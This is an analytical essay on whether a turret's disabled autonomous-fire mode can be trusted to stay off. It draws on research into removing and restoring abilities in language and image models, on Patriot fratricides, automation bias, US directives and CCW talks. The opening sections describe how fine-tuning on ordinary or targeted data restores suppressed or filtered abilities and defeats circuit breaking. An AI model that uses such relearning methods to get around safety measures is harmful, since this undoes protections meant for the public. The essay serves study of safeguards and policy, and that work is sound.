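O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). One model trained on unfiltered text. For the others, a filter removed documents that might contain biological knowledge relevant to weapons. The stricter filter removed about 8 per cent of the documents in the main phase of training and 9 per cent in a shorter final phase. For comparison, the researchers also suppressed the same knowledge after training with "circuit breaking", a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of an unwanted topic.

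On ordinary tests the two methods did about equally well. The researchers also tried to put the knowledge back by training the models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, in about 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models with existing protections added after training. Filtering caused no loss of general ability that the tests could detect.

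The researchers then retrained the models on ordinary Wikipedia text. The filtered models still lacked the knowledge, but circuit breaking soon stopped working. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) likewise found that training on harmless data can bring back content that a language model was supposed to have forgotten. An army that retrains a weapon's recognition software for a new camera or a snowy region might accidentally restore a suppressed ability.

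O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the barrier is small. The retraining took about 17 hours on two powerful chips, and anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands. They think good training data may be the real obstacle, since the makers of the data set they used reported spending over $200,000 on it and the accompanying tests. Filtered models could also use the missing knowledge when someone supplied it in text. None of the protections withstood retraining combined with supplied text.

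Later experiments mostly show that suppression after training is weak, but their results differ on how much better filtering the training data works. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), a suppressed model recovered within 50 steps of retraining (13 million tokens), while a model trained on strictly filtered data took 350 steps (92 million tokens). In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), restoring a model trained on text with individual medical tokens removed took 13 times as many tokens as restoring a suppressed model of 1.8 billion parameters. Restoring a model trained with whole documents removed took only 1.5 times as many.

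In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the training data and also suppressed medical knowledge at regular intervals during training. They then measured how much medical text a model needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. At about a billion parameters, a model trained with filtering alone needed 0.10 million tokens, roughly the length of a novel. Adding suppression after training raised this to 0.15 million, and adding suppression during training raised it to 2.09 million, or about twenty novels.

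Filtering failed after one novel in Glarou and Jaggi's study but survived 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*. The two studies used different models, subjects and criteria for recovery. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicted medical text, while *Deep Ignorance* measured whether it could answer difficult questions. The time needed to restore a learned ability therefore means little unless the criterion for recovery is stated.

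Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) retested the *Deep Ignorance* models in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, the most direct challenge to that paper. After a preparatory step that took little compute and 293 training updates, the filtered model answered 69.3 per cent of the questions it was training on, against 68.9 per cent for the unfiltered model. Without that step it reached only 58.5 per cent. On questions that neither model had trained on, the prepared filtered model still scored lower than the unfiltered model, at 54 per cent against 60. Rosati and colleagues limit their conclusion to these runs and this amount of training. Even so, an owner should not treat the resistance that O'Brien and colleagues measured as a guaranteed minimum, since a better attack may exist.

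Engineers can also remove the ability again if it returns. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) presents a removal method that, like earlier ones, does not withstand full retraining, but engineers can reapply the same adjustment afterwards. This would help an army that retrains its models often and wants the ability to stay off, but it would not stop an army that wants it back.

### From language models to target recognition

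The models in *Deep Ignorance* handled only text, while a turret's recognition model works on images. But researchers who tried to remove learned abilities from image models have run into a similar problem.

In a typical image model, the early layers turn a picture into features such as edges and shapes, and the last layer uses those features to choose a label. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) tested ways of making a model forget one class of picture in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, including aeroplanes and birds. When the researchers changed only the last layer, the model scored 0 per cent on the class it was meant to forget and about 93 per cent on the rest. A model trained from scratch without that class scored 0 per cent and about 95 per cent. The first model still had the features for the forgotten class because its early layers were unchanged, but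 someone who only showed pictures to the two models could not have told which one had them.

*Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions* (2026) also distinguishes removing the features from suppressing the label. *Decoupled Distillation to Erase* (2025) argues that changing the last layer alone does not count as forgetting. If the features for "person" are still there, an engineer could probably reconnect them to a label with only a modest set of labelled pictures and a short training run.

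So two lessons carry over fairly well. A score of zero is poor evidence that an ability is gone, and suppression is easier to undo than its test results suggest. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) adds that a model may acquire an ability after release that it never had, a caution that also applies to filtering.

These numbers do not apply to recognition models, which are often much smaller than these language models and should therefore take less computing power to retrain. Photographs of people are also among the easiest data to collect, so an attacker may not face the data scarcity that O'Brien and colleagues hoped would slow one down. Never training a turret on images of people might therefore delay a competent team by only an estimated few days or weeks. The delay could be much longer for something rare, such as a new type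 of enemy vehicle.

Filtering might not stop the gun from following a person. Some tracking software follows any moving patch that an operator marks on the screen, so a turret using it could aim at a farmer without having a label for "person". Similarly, the filtered language models could use knowledge that someone gave them.

Removing abilities from a model also doesn't change whether the airfield turret needs an operator's approval to fire. The model recognises drones, but the rule that the turret must wait for the button is in ordinary code or in the wiring. Removing "person" from the model narrows what the turret can recognise, but it may still fire on its own at everything else it recognises.

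That could change if engineers trained a weapon's whole behaviour from examples, including when to fire. Waiting for approval would then be a learned habit, and the evidence on protecting habits from retraining is less encouraging. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering harmful text out of training data did not reliably protect models against retraining that made them comply with harmful requests. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a few documents, but not for general tendencies, which a model can pick up almost anywhere.

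## If the function really is off, how much safer is the weapon?

Even if the turret's owner is telling the truth, and autonomous fire is off today and the operator must press a button for every shot, two dangers remain. The gun might fire when nobody means it to, because someone misunderstands the mode, a part fails or an intruder gets into the system. The operator might also approve whatever the software puts on the screen, in which case the approval step stops very little.

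Both dangers seem to have arisen with the same kind of weapon within two weeks. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Patriot fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles. Of its two modes, semi-automatic requires an operator's approval to fire, and automatic is supervised autonomy. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives the most detailed published account of the crews. Hawley, an army psychologist, first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s and led the army's effort to improve its crews' vigilance after the shootdowns.

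### The Tornado

The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time, while a Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises what the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry found.

As the pilot began his descent, the aircraft's flight path matched Patriot's stored profile of an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The profile was very broad because it covered many such missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq might have. The battery then sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Tornado did not answer because its IFF equipment had a fault, probably a loss of power that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery also lacked the codes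 for a simpler query that all coalition aircraft could answer.

The crew's screen now showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them, and they had about a minute to decide. They fired, and both men in the Tornado died. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

The board also says that the battery was operating "autonomously", but this refers to the crew's weak link with its battalion headquarters, not to the firing mode. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with a nearby battery. The published summary does not name the firing mode, but according to Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, the battery was in a semi-autonomous mode and the operator authorised the shot.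 That fits the board's view that a delay by the crew would probably have saved the aircraft. However, the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, called Patriot's operating protocol in the war "largely automatic", though it did not say which batteries it meant. It is still more likely that the operator approved the shot.

So the approval step worked as intended, in that a person looked at the screen and decided. US Central Command found no negligence. It concluded that the crew had followed the rules, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

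### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted another check before any launch. Hawley says they had batteries put their launchers on standby. The computers could stay in automatic mode, but no launcher would fire until someone returned it to "ready".

On 2 April the system reported an incoming ballistic missile. By Hawley's account, this was a false track caused by electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at the battalion command post ordered "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for a ballistic missile but found the F/A-18, and the interceptor destroyed it. Hawley thinks the director either did not know about the automatic mode or forgot it under pressure.

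The claim that nobody intended this shot is less certain than it sounds. Scharre tells the same story, but he cites correspondence with Hawley, so his account is not independent of Hawley's. Central Command's summary, quoted in the NBC News story *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, gives the same order of events. According to the summary, the command centre ordered a battery to "launch status", two missiles launched, and somebody had violated the procedures for reaching that status. But the quoted passages don't mention automatic mode, and they state that the staff "had to quickly launch a countermissile", which sounds as if they meant to fire.

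The accounts also differ about the target. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that operators at two batteries and the command centre all mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile. Hawley describes a phantom missile and a jet in the wrong place. The Defense Science Board's full report might settle this, but it is classified.

Hawley is probably right about the automatic shot. He had unusual access, and his version explains how an order to get ready could end in a launch. The director's intention is harder to establish from outside.

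If he is right, the block worked until an order that did not mention autonomous fire removed it. That matters for any weapon with a disabled function. Someone at the airfield could make the same mistake by reconnecting the turret's firing circuit for a routine test without checking the software's mode.

### Modes, faults and intruders

People also lose track of modes on machines that aren't weapons. In 2017 the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* turned into the path of a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) describes how the commanding officer had put the steering system into backup mode about an hour earlier. That mode removed built-in safeguards and let sailors at several stations take over the steering, and the crew became confused about which station controlled which propeller. The officer had got used to backup mode, partly because he did not understand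 some of the automatic functions.

A display can be wrong even when the crew reads it correctly. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which Scharre retells, a pressure valve stuck open and its indicator light also failed. The operators took two hours and twenty minutes to discover the problem. A lamp marked APPROVAL on the turret's console shows only what some sensor or line of code registers, so it could stay lit after the contact behind it had jammed shut.

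Scharre also argues that enemies would have strong reasons to hack an autonomous weapon and turn it against its owner's forces. An intruder could switch on a function that is disabled in software but still installed, but could not close a firing circuit that only works by hand. The intruder could still trick the operator into firing by feeding them false information.

### Why people approve wrong targets

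The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had learned to approve what the system recommended. The British inquiry found that Patriot crews were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Army researchers quoted by Scharre saw automation bias, which they defined as an "unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation".

Hawley puts much of the blame on the army, which had shortened training after the 1991 Gulf War and drilled crews in routines. US policy required "positive human control" of such weapons, but nobody had clearly defined the term, and in practice it could mean little more than "a warm body" at the console. He also quotes a general who described the job as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by a minute of panic. In his view, a badly trained crew makes an automated weapon fully automatic, whatever mode it is set to.

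Patriot is not unusual in this. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, catalogued 28 air defence systems and found that operators had moved from active control to passive supervision. They argue that an operator needs to understand how the system picks targets and where it goes wrong, know the wider situation, and be able to question what the system proposes. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado met none of these conditions. Their training had covered generic threats rather than false alarms, they lacked a full picture of the airspace, and they had a minute to decide whether to fire.

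Better operators might not have helped much. Ding argues that even an experienced crew would have had too little time and information to overrule Patriot's classification. The operator and the computer were relying on the same silent IFF. He adds that operational tests had already revealed a misclassification problem, which nobody corrected or covered in training. ARI's policy paper *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues more generally that the conditions for meaningful oversight are "largely fixed" once a weapon is in service. That seems about right for Patriot. The army changed its training and added oversight after 2003, but Hawley reports that similar incidents still occurred in later tests.

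Experimental evidence on how readily people defer to a machine is more mixed. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task, with advice from either a person or an AI. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable. If this holds for soldiers, a short introductory course on AI could be worse than no course or a thorough one.

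*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared a group from the US Military Academy with the general public and found the military group less prone to automation bias, which is somewhat reassuring. But no experiment reproduces a minute under an apparent missile attack, and the paper notes that the danger can come from decisions high in an organisation rather than from the operator. Patriot looks like such a case, since its crews trusted the system as their army had taught them to.

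### Ukraine and Iran

The number of targets has grown enormously since 2003. Ukraine's Avengers software searches drone and camera footage and can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, according to a 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief. That is about one every 50 seconds. With ten analysts on duty at all times, each target could get about eight minutes of review, so the time available depends heavily on staffing. Avengers doesn't fire anything, and people still validate the targets and decide which are worth scarce ammunition. The article warns that tired staff may rubber-stamp the list, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

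Similar worries followed the American campaign against Iran that began in February 2026. In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). This testimony comes from critics and doesn't establish how long anyone spent on a target.

Lack of time is only part of the problem. Ramos, a former US Army Ranger officer, authorised his men in Afghanistan in 2009 to fire on what he believed were enemy fighters. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all supported that belief. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), he writes that he had air support, good communications and elite troops, and "still got it wrong".

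### How many wrong shots an approver prevents

An example with invented figures shows how much depends on the operator. Suppose the turret's software proposes 1,000 targets in a year and 2 per cent of them, or 20, are not hostile drones. The catch rate is the share of those 20 that the operator rejects.

Wrong shots fired = targets proposed × share that are wrong × (1 − catch rate)

| Catch rate | Wrong shots prevented | Wrong shots fired |
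|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18 | 2 |
| 50% | 10 | 10 |
| 10% | 2 | 18 |
| 0% | 0 | 20 |

An operator who catches 90 per cent of the turret's mistakes makes it ten times safer in this respect. Catching half has the same effect as halving the software's error rate, and at 10 per cent the approval step prevents few wrong shots. A heavier workload makes this worse because there are more targets and each gets less attention. If the turret proposes 10,000 targets instead of 1,000 and the hurried operator's catch rate drops from 90 to 50 per cent, wrong shots rise fiftyfold, from 2 to 100.

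Even a tiny error rate can produce many wrong targets when nearly everything in the sky is friendly, so the 2 per cent may be less pessimistic than it looks. The Defense Science Board counted 41,000 coalition flights in Iraq and nine ballistic missile engagements. If software misclassified one flight in 10,000, it would propose about four friendly aircraft to the operator alongside the nine missiles, and almost a third of the proposed targets would be wrong. In practice, two of the eleven engagements were against friendly aircraft.

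An average catch rate can also hide the errors that matter most. Suppose 15 of the turret's 20 wrong targets are birds, which the operator can easily recognise on the screen, and five are light aircraft that look like large drones. An operator who rejects every bird and no aircraft has a catch rate of 75 per cent, but all five remaining shots are at aircraft with people on board. The operator is least useful when the screen shows only the evidence that misled the software. This is roughly what went wrong with the Tornado.

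Unintended activation fits into the same sum. Suppose that for 1 per cent of the year the turret is in AUTO without anyone knowing, so the operator catches nothing during that time. With a 90 per cent catch rate otherwise, this adds about 0.2 of a wrong shot a year. A fall in the catch rate to 50 per cent adds eight. On these numbers, an owner who wants fewer wrong shots should worry more about the operator's attention than about the switch. (The comparison would change if the slip tended to happen when the sky was full of friendly aircraft, as it was over Iraq.)

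Requiring approval can also let real drones through. If the same operator wrongly rejects 3 per cent of the 980 real drones, about 29 escape. The Cipher Brief's article argues that in a mass attack, waiting for a person to approve each interception can lead to more deaths than letting the weapon fire under supervision. Ukraine's Octopus interceptor, which brings down Russian drones in flight, does not require that approval. The argument is strong for a weapon that fires at drones in an otherwise empty sky, but much weaker for a gun that can also aim at people.

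### What approval can still do

The Defense Science Board studied both shootdowns and recommended more operator involvement and control. Ding calls this an end-of-pipe solution, meaning it leaves the operator to deal with a design that nobody has fixed. He has a point, but an army can both improve the design and keep the operator involved.

An operator with outside knowledge and a reason to doubt can stop a very large error. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, so he reported a malfunction. He was right. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflected off clouds. Scharre notes that nobody knows what Petrov's superiors would have done if he had reported a real attack, but his report kept a technical fault from feeding a crisis. Unlike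 the Tornado crew, he could check the machine's report against what he knew about strategy.

Requiring human approval also makes someone responsible for the shot. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his own, and he now argues against leaving such decisions to machines in close ground combat. But blame can fall on whoever was closest to the incident. In the F/A-18 case, an army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, which Hawley thought undeserved because the crews had done what the army trained them to do. After the *McCain* collision, the navy dismissed the ship's top officers, but Ding points out that nobody responsible for the software was held to account.

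The best argument for keeping the approval step may be that it can limit the harm when one fault spreads across many weapons. If a bad update makes 200 turrets classify light aircraft as drones, and all of them fire on their own, each will shoot at the first light aircraft it detects. Scharre argues that thousands of people, by contrast, are very unlikely to make precisely the same mistake. Even operators who usually miss the error would help. If each has a 30 per cent chance of catching it, the chance that ten in a row all miss it is about 3 per cent, and one who notices can warn the rest. This calculation assumes that the operators judge independently, but crews whose army has taught them all to trust the screen may tend to miss the same errors.

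People can also stop a weapon after its first mistake. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the US Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without specific approval from its own controllers. The units launched no more missiles in that war. Hawley considers it lucky that no more ballistic missiles came, because there would often have been too little time to get approval.

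## Does the law count a function that is switched off?

People who live beside the airfield probably can't rely on the law to hold the turret's owner to the promise of operator approval. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The general laws of war and the owner's own military regulations apply to the turret, but they mostly govern what people do with a weapon, so an army rarely breaks them by owning a function that it leaves off.

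Civilian gun law is much more developed on this question. Legislators and judges have had to decide what "off" means for rifles that once fired automatically, because people sometimes convert them back to automatic fire.

### What a weapon can do and how people use it

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, mainly regulates how weapons are used. It requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026). A commander may well break these rules by setting the turret to AUTO beside a busy footpath, but not simply by having a turret with that setting.

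Other rules apply to the weapon itself. In 1995 states added a protocol on blinding lasers to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty under which they now discuss autonomous weapons. The protocol forbids them to use or transfer lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, even if blinding is only "one of their combat functions". If a treaty applied that wording to autonomous fire, it would cover a turret with an AUTO mode even if the turret was always set to wait for human approval before firing.

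It can be hard to show that someone broke a rule about use, because an outsider needs to know who or what decided to fire at a particular moment, and Anews notes that public information does not always establish this. A rule about ability is easier to apply to a machine in a hangar, but few states would agree to one that covered every gun that engineers could easily make autonomous.

### What Directive 3000.09 says about modes

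The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) binds only the department's own people, but it covers modes in unusual detail. It defines an autonomous weapon by ability, as one that "can select and engage targets" without further operator input, but a semi-autonomous weapon by intention, as one that "is intended to only engage" targets that an operator has selected. If a turret has a working AUTO mode but standing orders forbid its use, the turret fits both definitions.

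The rules on senior review address the question more directly. Weapons "with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes of operation" generally need approval from three senior officials. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt only if they have no modes "in which they are intended to function as an autonomous weapon system". Whatever the standing orders are, the designers of a working AUTO mode presumably meant the turret to fire on its own in that mode, so under this wording the turret needs review.

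The directive's flow chart is more lenient than its text. The chart lets a weapon skip the review if the weapon is "only intended to be used" as a semi-autonomous one, and an army could truthfully say that about a turret whose AUTO mode it has forbidden. The text is probably the better guide, because the chart is only an aid. But a programme office that wanted to avoid a review could point to the chart.

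The directive also exempts some weapons that do fire on their own. A weapon supervised by an operator needs no senior review if it defends a staffed base against sudden or massed attacks and fires only at materiel (roughly, equipment and not people). So the owner of the airfield turret could switch it from operator approval to supervised autonomy against drones without asking the three officials. The exemption also covers a gun that defends a crewed vehicle. The 2023 version also exempts supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and boats, which would cover the plan to put the Bullfrog on uncrewed vessels, as long as it fires only at drones.

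Here is how the rules seem to apply to several versions of the turret.

| Turret | Autonomous under the definition? | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Can aim at people; AUTO works but orders forbid it | Yes, on the word "can" | Yes on the text, arguably no on the flow chart |
| Can aim at people; the software has no AUTO mode | No | Not until someone proposes to add one |
| Can aim at people; only the operator's button can close the firing circuit | No, as wired | Not until someone proposes to rewire it |
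| Fires at drones over a staffed base while an operator watches | Yes | No, exempt |
| Fires at drones with nobody watching | Yes | Yes |

Even when a weapon is exempt, the Pentagon's acquisition guidance is supposed to require a written record of why. For a gun with a disabled function, that record would show whether the programme office counted the function. But the record is internal, and the department says little about the reviews. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a spokesperson said the department could not comment on the process for any particular weapon. Human Rights Watch found that, as of 2019, no weapon was known to have gone through senior review.

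### Changes, switches and lost links

The directive bars regional and other top commanders from letting their forces employ or modify a weapon outside the exemptions without specific approval. The word "employ" matters for a disabled function because a crew that selects AUTO has not modified anything. On paper, selecting AUTO therefore needs the same approval as rewriting the software.

A weapon that has already passed senior review needs another one if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change enough to fall outside the original approval. After the first operational tests, testers also have to check that later software changes have not weakened critical safety features, and identify any new operating states. If an update gives the turret a new route from approval to AUTO, the Pentagon's test office may order the whole system to repeat operational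 testing. The office may not have enough staff to do so. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

Other requirements make a disabled function easier to restore. Before fielding an autonomous weapon that needs senior review, officials must verify that programmers can change it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. This is sensible for safety, but programmers could probably make such a weapon autonomous just as quickly.

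The rules on activating and deactivating functions have a similar limit. The console must clearly show what the operator has to do, what the machine will do and its current state. The department must also be able to disengage or deactivate a deployed AI system that misbehaves. These requirements help the owner stop a running weapon. The directive also calls for protection against tampering, but mainly to keep out unauthorised people, who do not include an owner wanting to switch the function back on.

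The 2023 directive dropped the 2012 version's separate clause on lost communications. That clause required that, if its link failed, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform must not start choosing and attacking targets that no operator had selected. The 2023 directive covers the problem only indirectly. It lists degraded communications and jamming as possible causes of "failure", which designers must make less likely and less harmful. It also requires a weapon that cannot finish an attack within the limits its commander intended to stop or get more input from the operator. A gun that holds fire when the link drops meets this requirement. A gun that switches to supervised autonomy might also meet it if its designers and commanders planned for that, but an operator would find it hard to supervise the gun without a link.

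### A directive due for replacement

Liang, writing in mid-2026, dates the last update to January 2023, so the wording apparently stayed the same through 2025. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered a new version within 90 days, or by early September, and a review every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met that deadline, so the 2023 wording may already be out of date. US law requires the defence secretary to tell Congress's defence committees about any change within 30 days and explain it, but the public might learn of it later.

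The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026 without public announcement, envisages AI that starts actions while people monitor it, and says future wars "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". In *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV, a Pentagon official says a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The two statements can both be true, but because the official was describing present practice, the assurance does little to show that autonomous fire will stay off.

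The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would make the directive's review process a legal requirement. According to Liang, it would also require weapons to record how they selected targets and to have a fail-safe that allows manual control, and would create a register of failures and near misses. The committee still endorses autonomous weapons and wants the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of them. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon, and it is uncertain which provisions will survive. Records of target selection could be useful evidence about a disabled function, provided someone outside the armed forces is allowed to see them.

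### Legal reviews of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". South Korea and the United Arab Emirates are parties to the protocol, so each must do its own review, even of a gun it buys from a foreign maker. The United States is not a party but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy, and Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review when it buys or modifies a weapon with autonomous functions.

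Article 36 doesn't mention modes, so it is open to interpretation whether a review must cover a mode the state promises not to use. The Red Cross's 1987 commentary on the protocol says a state should judge a weapon by the normal use expected at the time of the review, and need not foresee every possible misuse. A state could argue from this that AUTO is not part of normal use.

That argument is weak if the crew's manual explains AUTO and anyone at the console can select it. The army can hardly say that it never expected anyone to use the mode, and "some or all circumstances" is broad enough to include an attack by a hundred drones at once. The argument is much stronger if engineers left the function out of the software altogether. In cases between these two, a lawyer would have to ask how easily the crew could restore the function and why the army had kept it.

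A thorough review can make a disabled function easier to use later. If the lawyers examine AUTO and approve it, the army can switch it on without a new review. If they approve the turret only for firing with an operator's approval, switching AUTO on arguably creates a new method of warfare, and the army should ask them for another review. An outsider who hears that a gun "passed legal review" would need to know which modes the lawyers examined, but usually can't find out because states rarely publish these reviews.

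The time allowed for legal review is also getting shorter. In September 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, signed a memo on speeding up anti-drone weapons. It calls for legal reviews within 10 days of the lawyers receiving the information they need, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. It also stops the services from repeating a safety review of the same system for the same use, unless a material change creates new risk. Switching on a dormant autonomous mode ought to count as a material change, but someone has to notice and report it, and the hardware will look the same as before.

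### The UN text and the word "can"

The UN group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons spent three years on a text that could become the basis of an international agreement. Its chair told the United Nations (2026) preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The report contains "elements of an instrument", and the group deliberately left open whether that instrument would be binding.

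The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the previous December, described these weapons as ones that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without a person intervening. The June 2026 draft kept the phrase. As in the American directive, the important word is "can". A state with a locked AUTO mode could say that its turret cannot do this while the lock is on, and a critic could reply that it can do so a second after the sergeant types the password. The word "can" does not settle the dispute, because it leaves open how much work someone may do on the weapon first.

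A characterisation like this also decides only which weapons the agreement covers. If the agreement's prohibitions and restrictions apply only to use, a state could accept that its locked turret is an autonomous weapon and still be free to keep it.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) wants a binding ban on autonomous weapons "designed or used to target humans directly", which would close some of this gap. Because the wording covers design as well as use, a weapon built for that purpose would be banned even if its owner kept the function off. The Super aEgis II would probably fall under the ban even if every customer used the approval mode, since DODAAM designed the gun to carry out every step itself. The Bullfrog is harder to place. Its software can identify people, but its maker could argue that protections against firing at them without human oversight are part of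 the design.

The ICRC also wants to ban weapons whose effects nobody can predict. For weapons it would not ban, it proposes limits on targets, area and time, and an effective way to deactivate the weapon, according to Al Bayan's *من يقرر إطلاق النار؟* ("Who decides to fire?"). "Deactivate" here means stopping a weapon already running. A state could meet that requirement without giving anyone a reason to believe that autonomous fire is normally off.

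Campaigners for a treaty want something close to the ICRC's proposals, but their definitions vary. A joint statement in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) describes autonomous weapons as systems that "select and engage targets based on sensor processing rather than human input". Because it says "select" rather than "can select", a turret that waits for approval falls outside the description. The wording may only be shorthand, since it comes from a press release, but negotiators will have to decide whether a treaty covers all weapons that can select and engage targets on their own or only those that do.

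### What the review conference decided

States took up the experts' report at the CCW's review conference in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on a protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict how states develop and use others. About 100 states supported binding rules, Al Bayan reports, citing Reuters. In a UN General Assembly committee the month before, 163 states had backed a call for negotiations.

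The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules and said that existing humanitarian law was enough. For a disabled function, this mostly means that nobody outside the owner's government has any say until someone uses it unlawfully. The CCW works by consensus, so a few states could block what the majority wanted. Russia also fought over procedure. It objected to the agenda and wanted to confine the European Union and other observers to a single session. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), relaying The Guardian, says that Russia dragged out the talks to prevent tighter limits. (The Ukrainian headline says that Russia blocked the agreement.)

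The conference ended with a compromise under which the experts will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend what legal force it should have. The mandate says "develop" because some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) that the way to a binding instrument was "still open". The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

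A treaty rule on disabled functions is therefore unlikely before 2029, and there may never be one. The CCW also has no inspectors, so even if states agreed that a locked mode counts, they would still need a way to find out who has one.

### How gun law defines "off"

US federal law is much more precise about machine guns. It covers any weapon that shoots automatically, is designed to, or "can be readily restored" to do so. The last phrase makes the time needed to restore automatic fire part of the definition, so a gun can still count as a machine gun even if it does not fire automatically today.

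Courts have had to decide how much work restoring a weapon can take before it no longer counts as "readily" restored. Two cases from 2006 involved M14s, military rifles made by TRW, that no longer fired automatically. In one, a federal appeals court counted the rifle as a machine gun because it had all the necessary parts and restoring it would take no more than six hours. The judges refused to set a limit in hours alone. In the other, a different appeals court found that two hours' work with ordinary tools and a simple welder was well within the meaning of "readily".

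In 1973 an appeals court went further, ruling that a gun could be "readily" restored even if the work took about eight hours in a properly equipped machine shop. But in 1980 a trial court refused to count guns that only a master gunsmith with $65,000 worth of equipment could have restored. In 2022 the federal firearms agency listed eight factors to consider, including time, skill, tools, cost and whether parts are available.

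By this standard, few of the ways to switch off the turret would count as "off", since a crew, a technician or an electrician could reverse most of them within a working day. Removing something that the owner cannot easily replace, such as a targeting model with no surviving copy, would most likely count.

US law also treats some conversion parts as machine guns, even when they are not installed in a rifle. The equivalent for the turret would be the maker's other software build, which lets it fire without approval. If the law counted that build as a weapon wherever it was stored, it would be harder for an army to say that its guns are safe while keeping the build on a laptop.

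### Certificates for guns that no longer work

The European Union has concentrated on making the change permanent. In January 2015 one of the Paris attackers used rifles that a Slovak shop had sold as blank-firing models and someone had converted back to fire live ammunition. That December the EU adopted common standards for deactivating firearms, which took effect in April 2016.

The standards set out which parts a gunsmith must cut, drill or weld for each type of gun. Nobody should then be able to make the gun work again by removing, replacing or altering an essential part. A national authority checks the result, marks the parts and issues a certificate, so a buyer doesn't have to rely on the seller's word.

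A gun deactivated in this way cannot fire at all, but the turret's owner still wants to shoot down drones. A closer comparison is an automatic rifle that someone has altered to fire one shot at a time. Since 2017, EU law has put such rifles in the same prohibited category as automatic ones, with exceptions for some owners. If a treaty copied this rule, a turret that once had an AUTO mode would stay in the strictest class even after its owner removed that mode.

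### Why software is different

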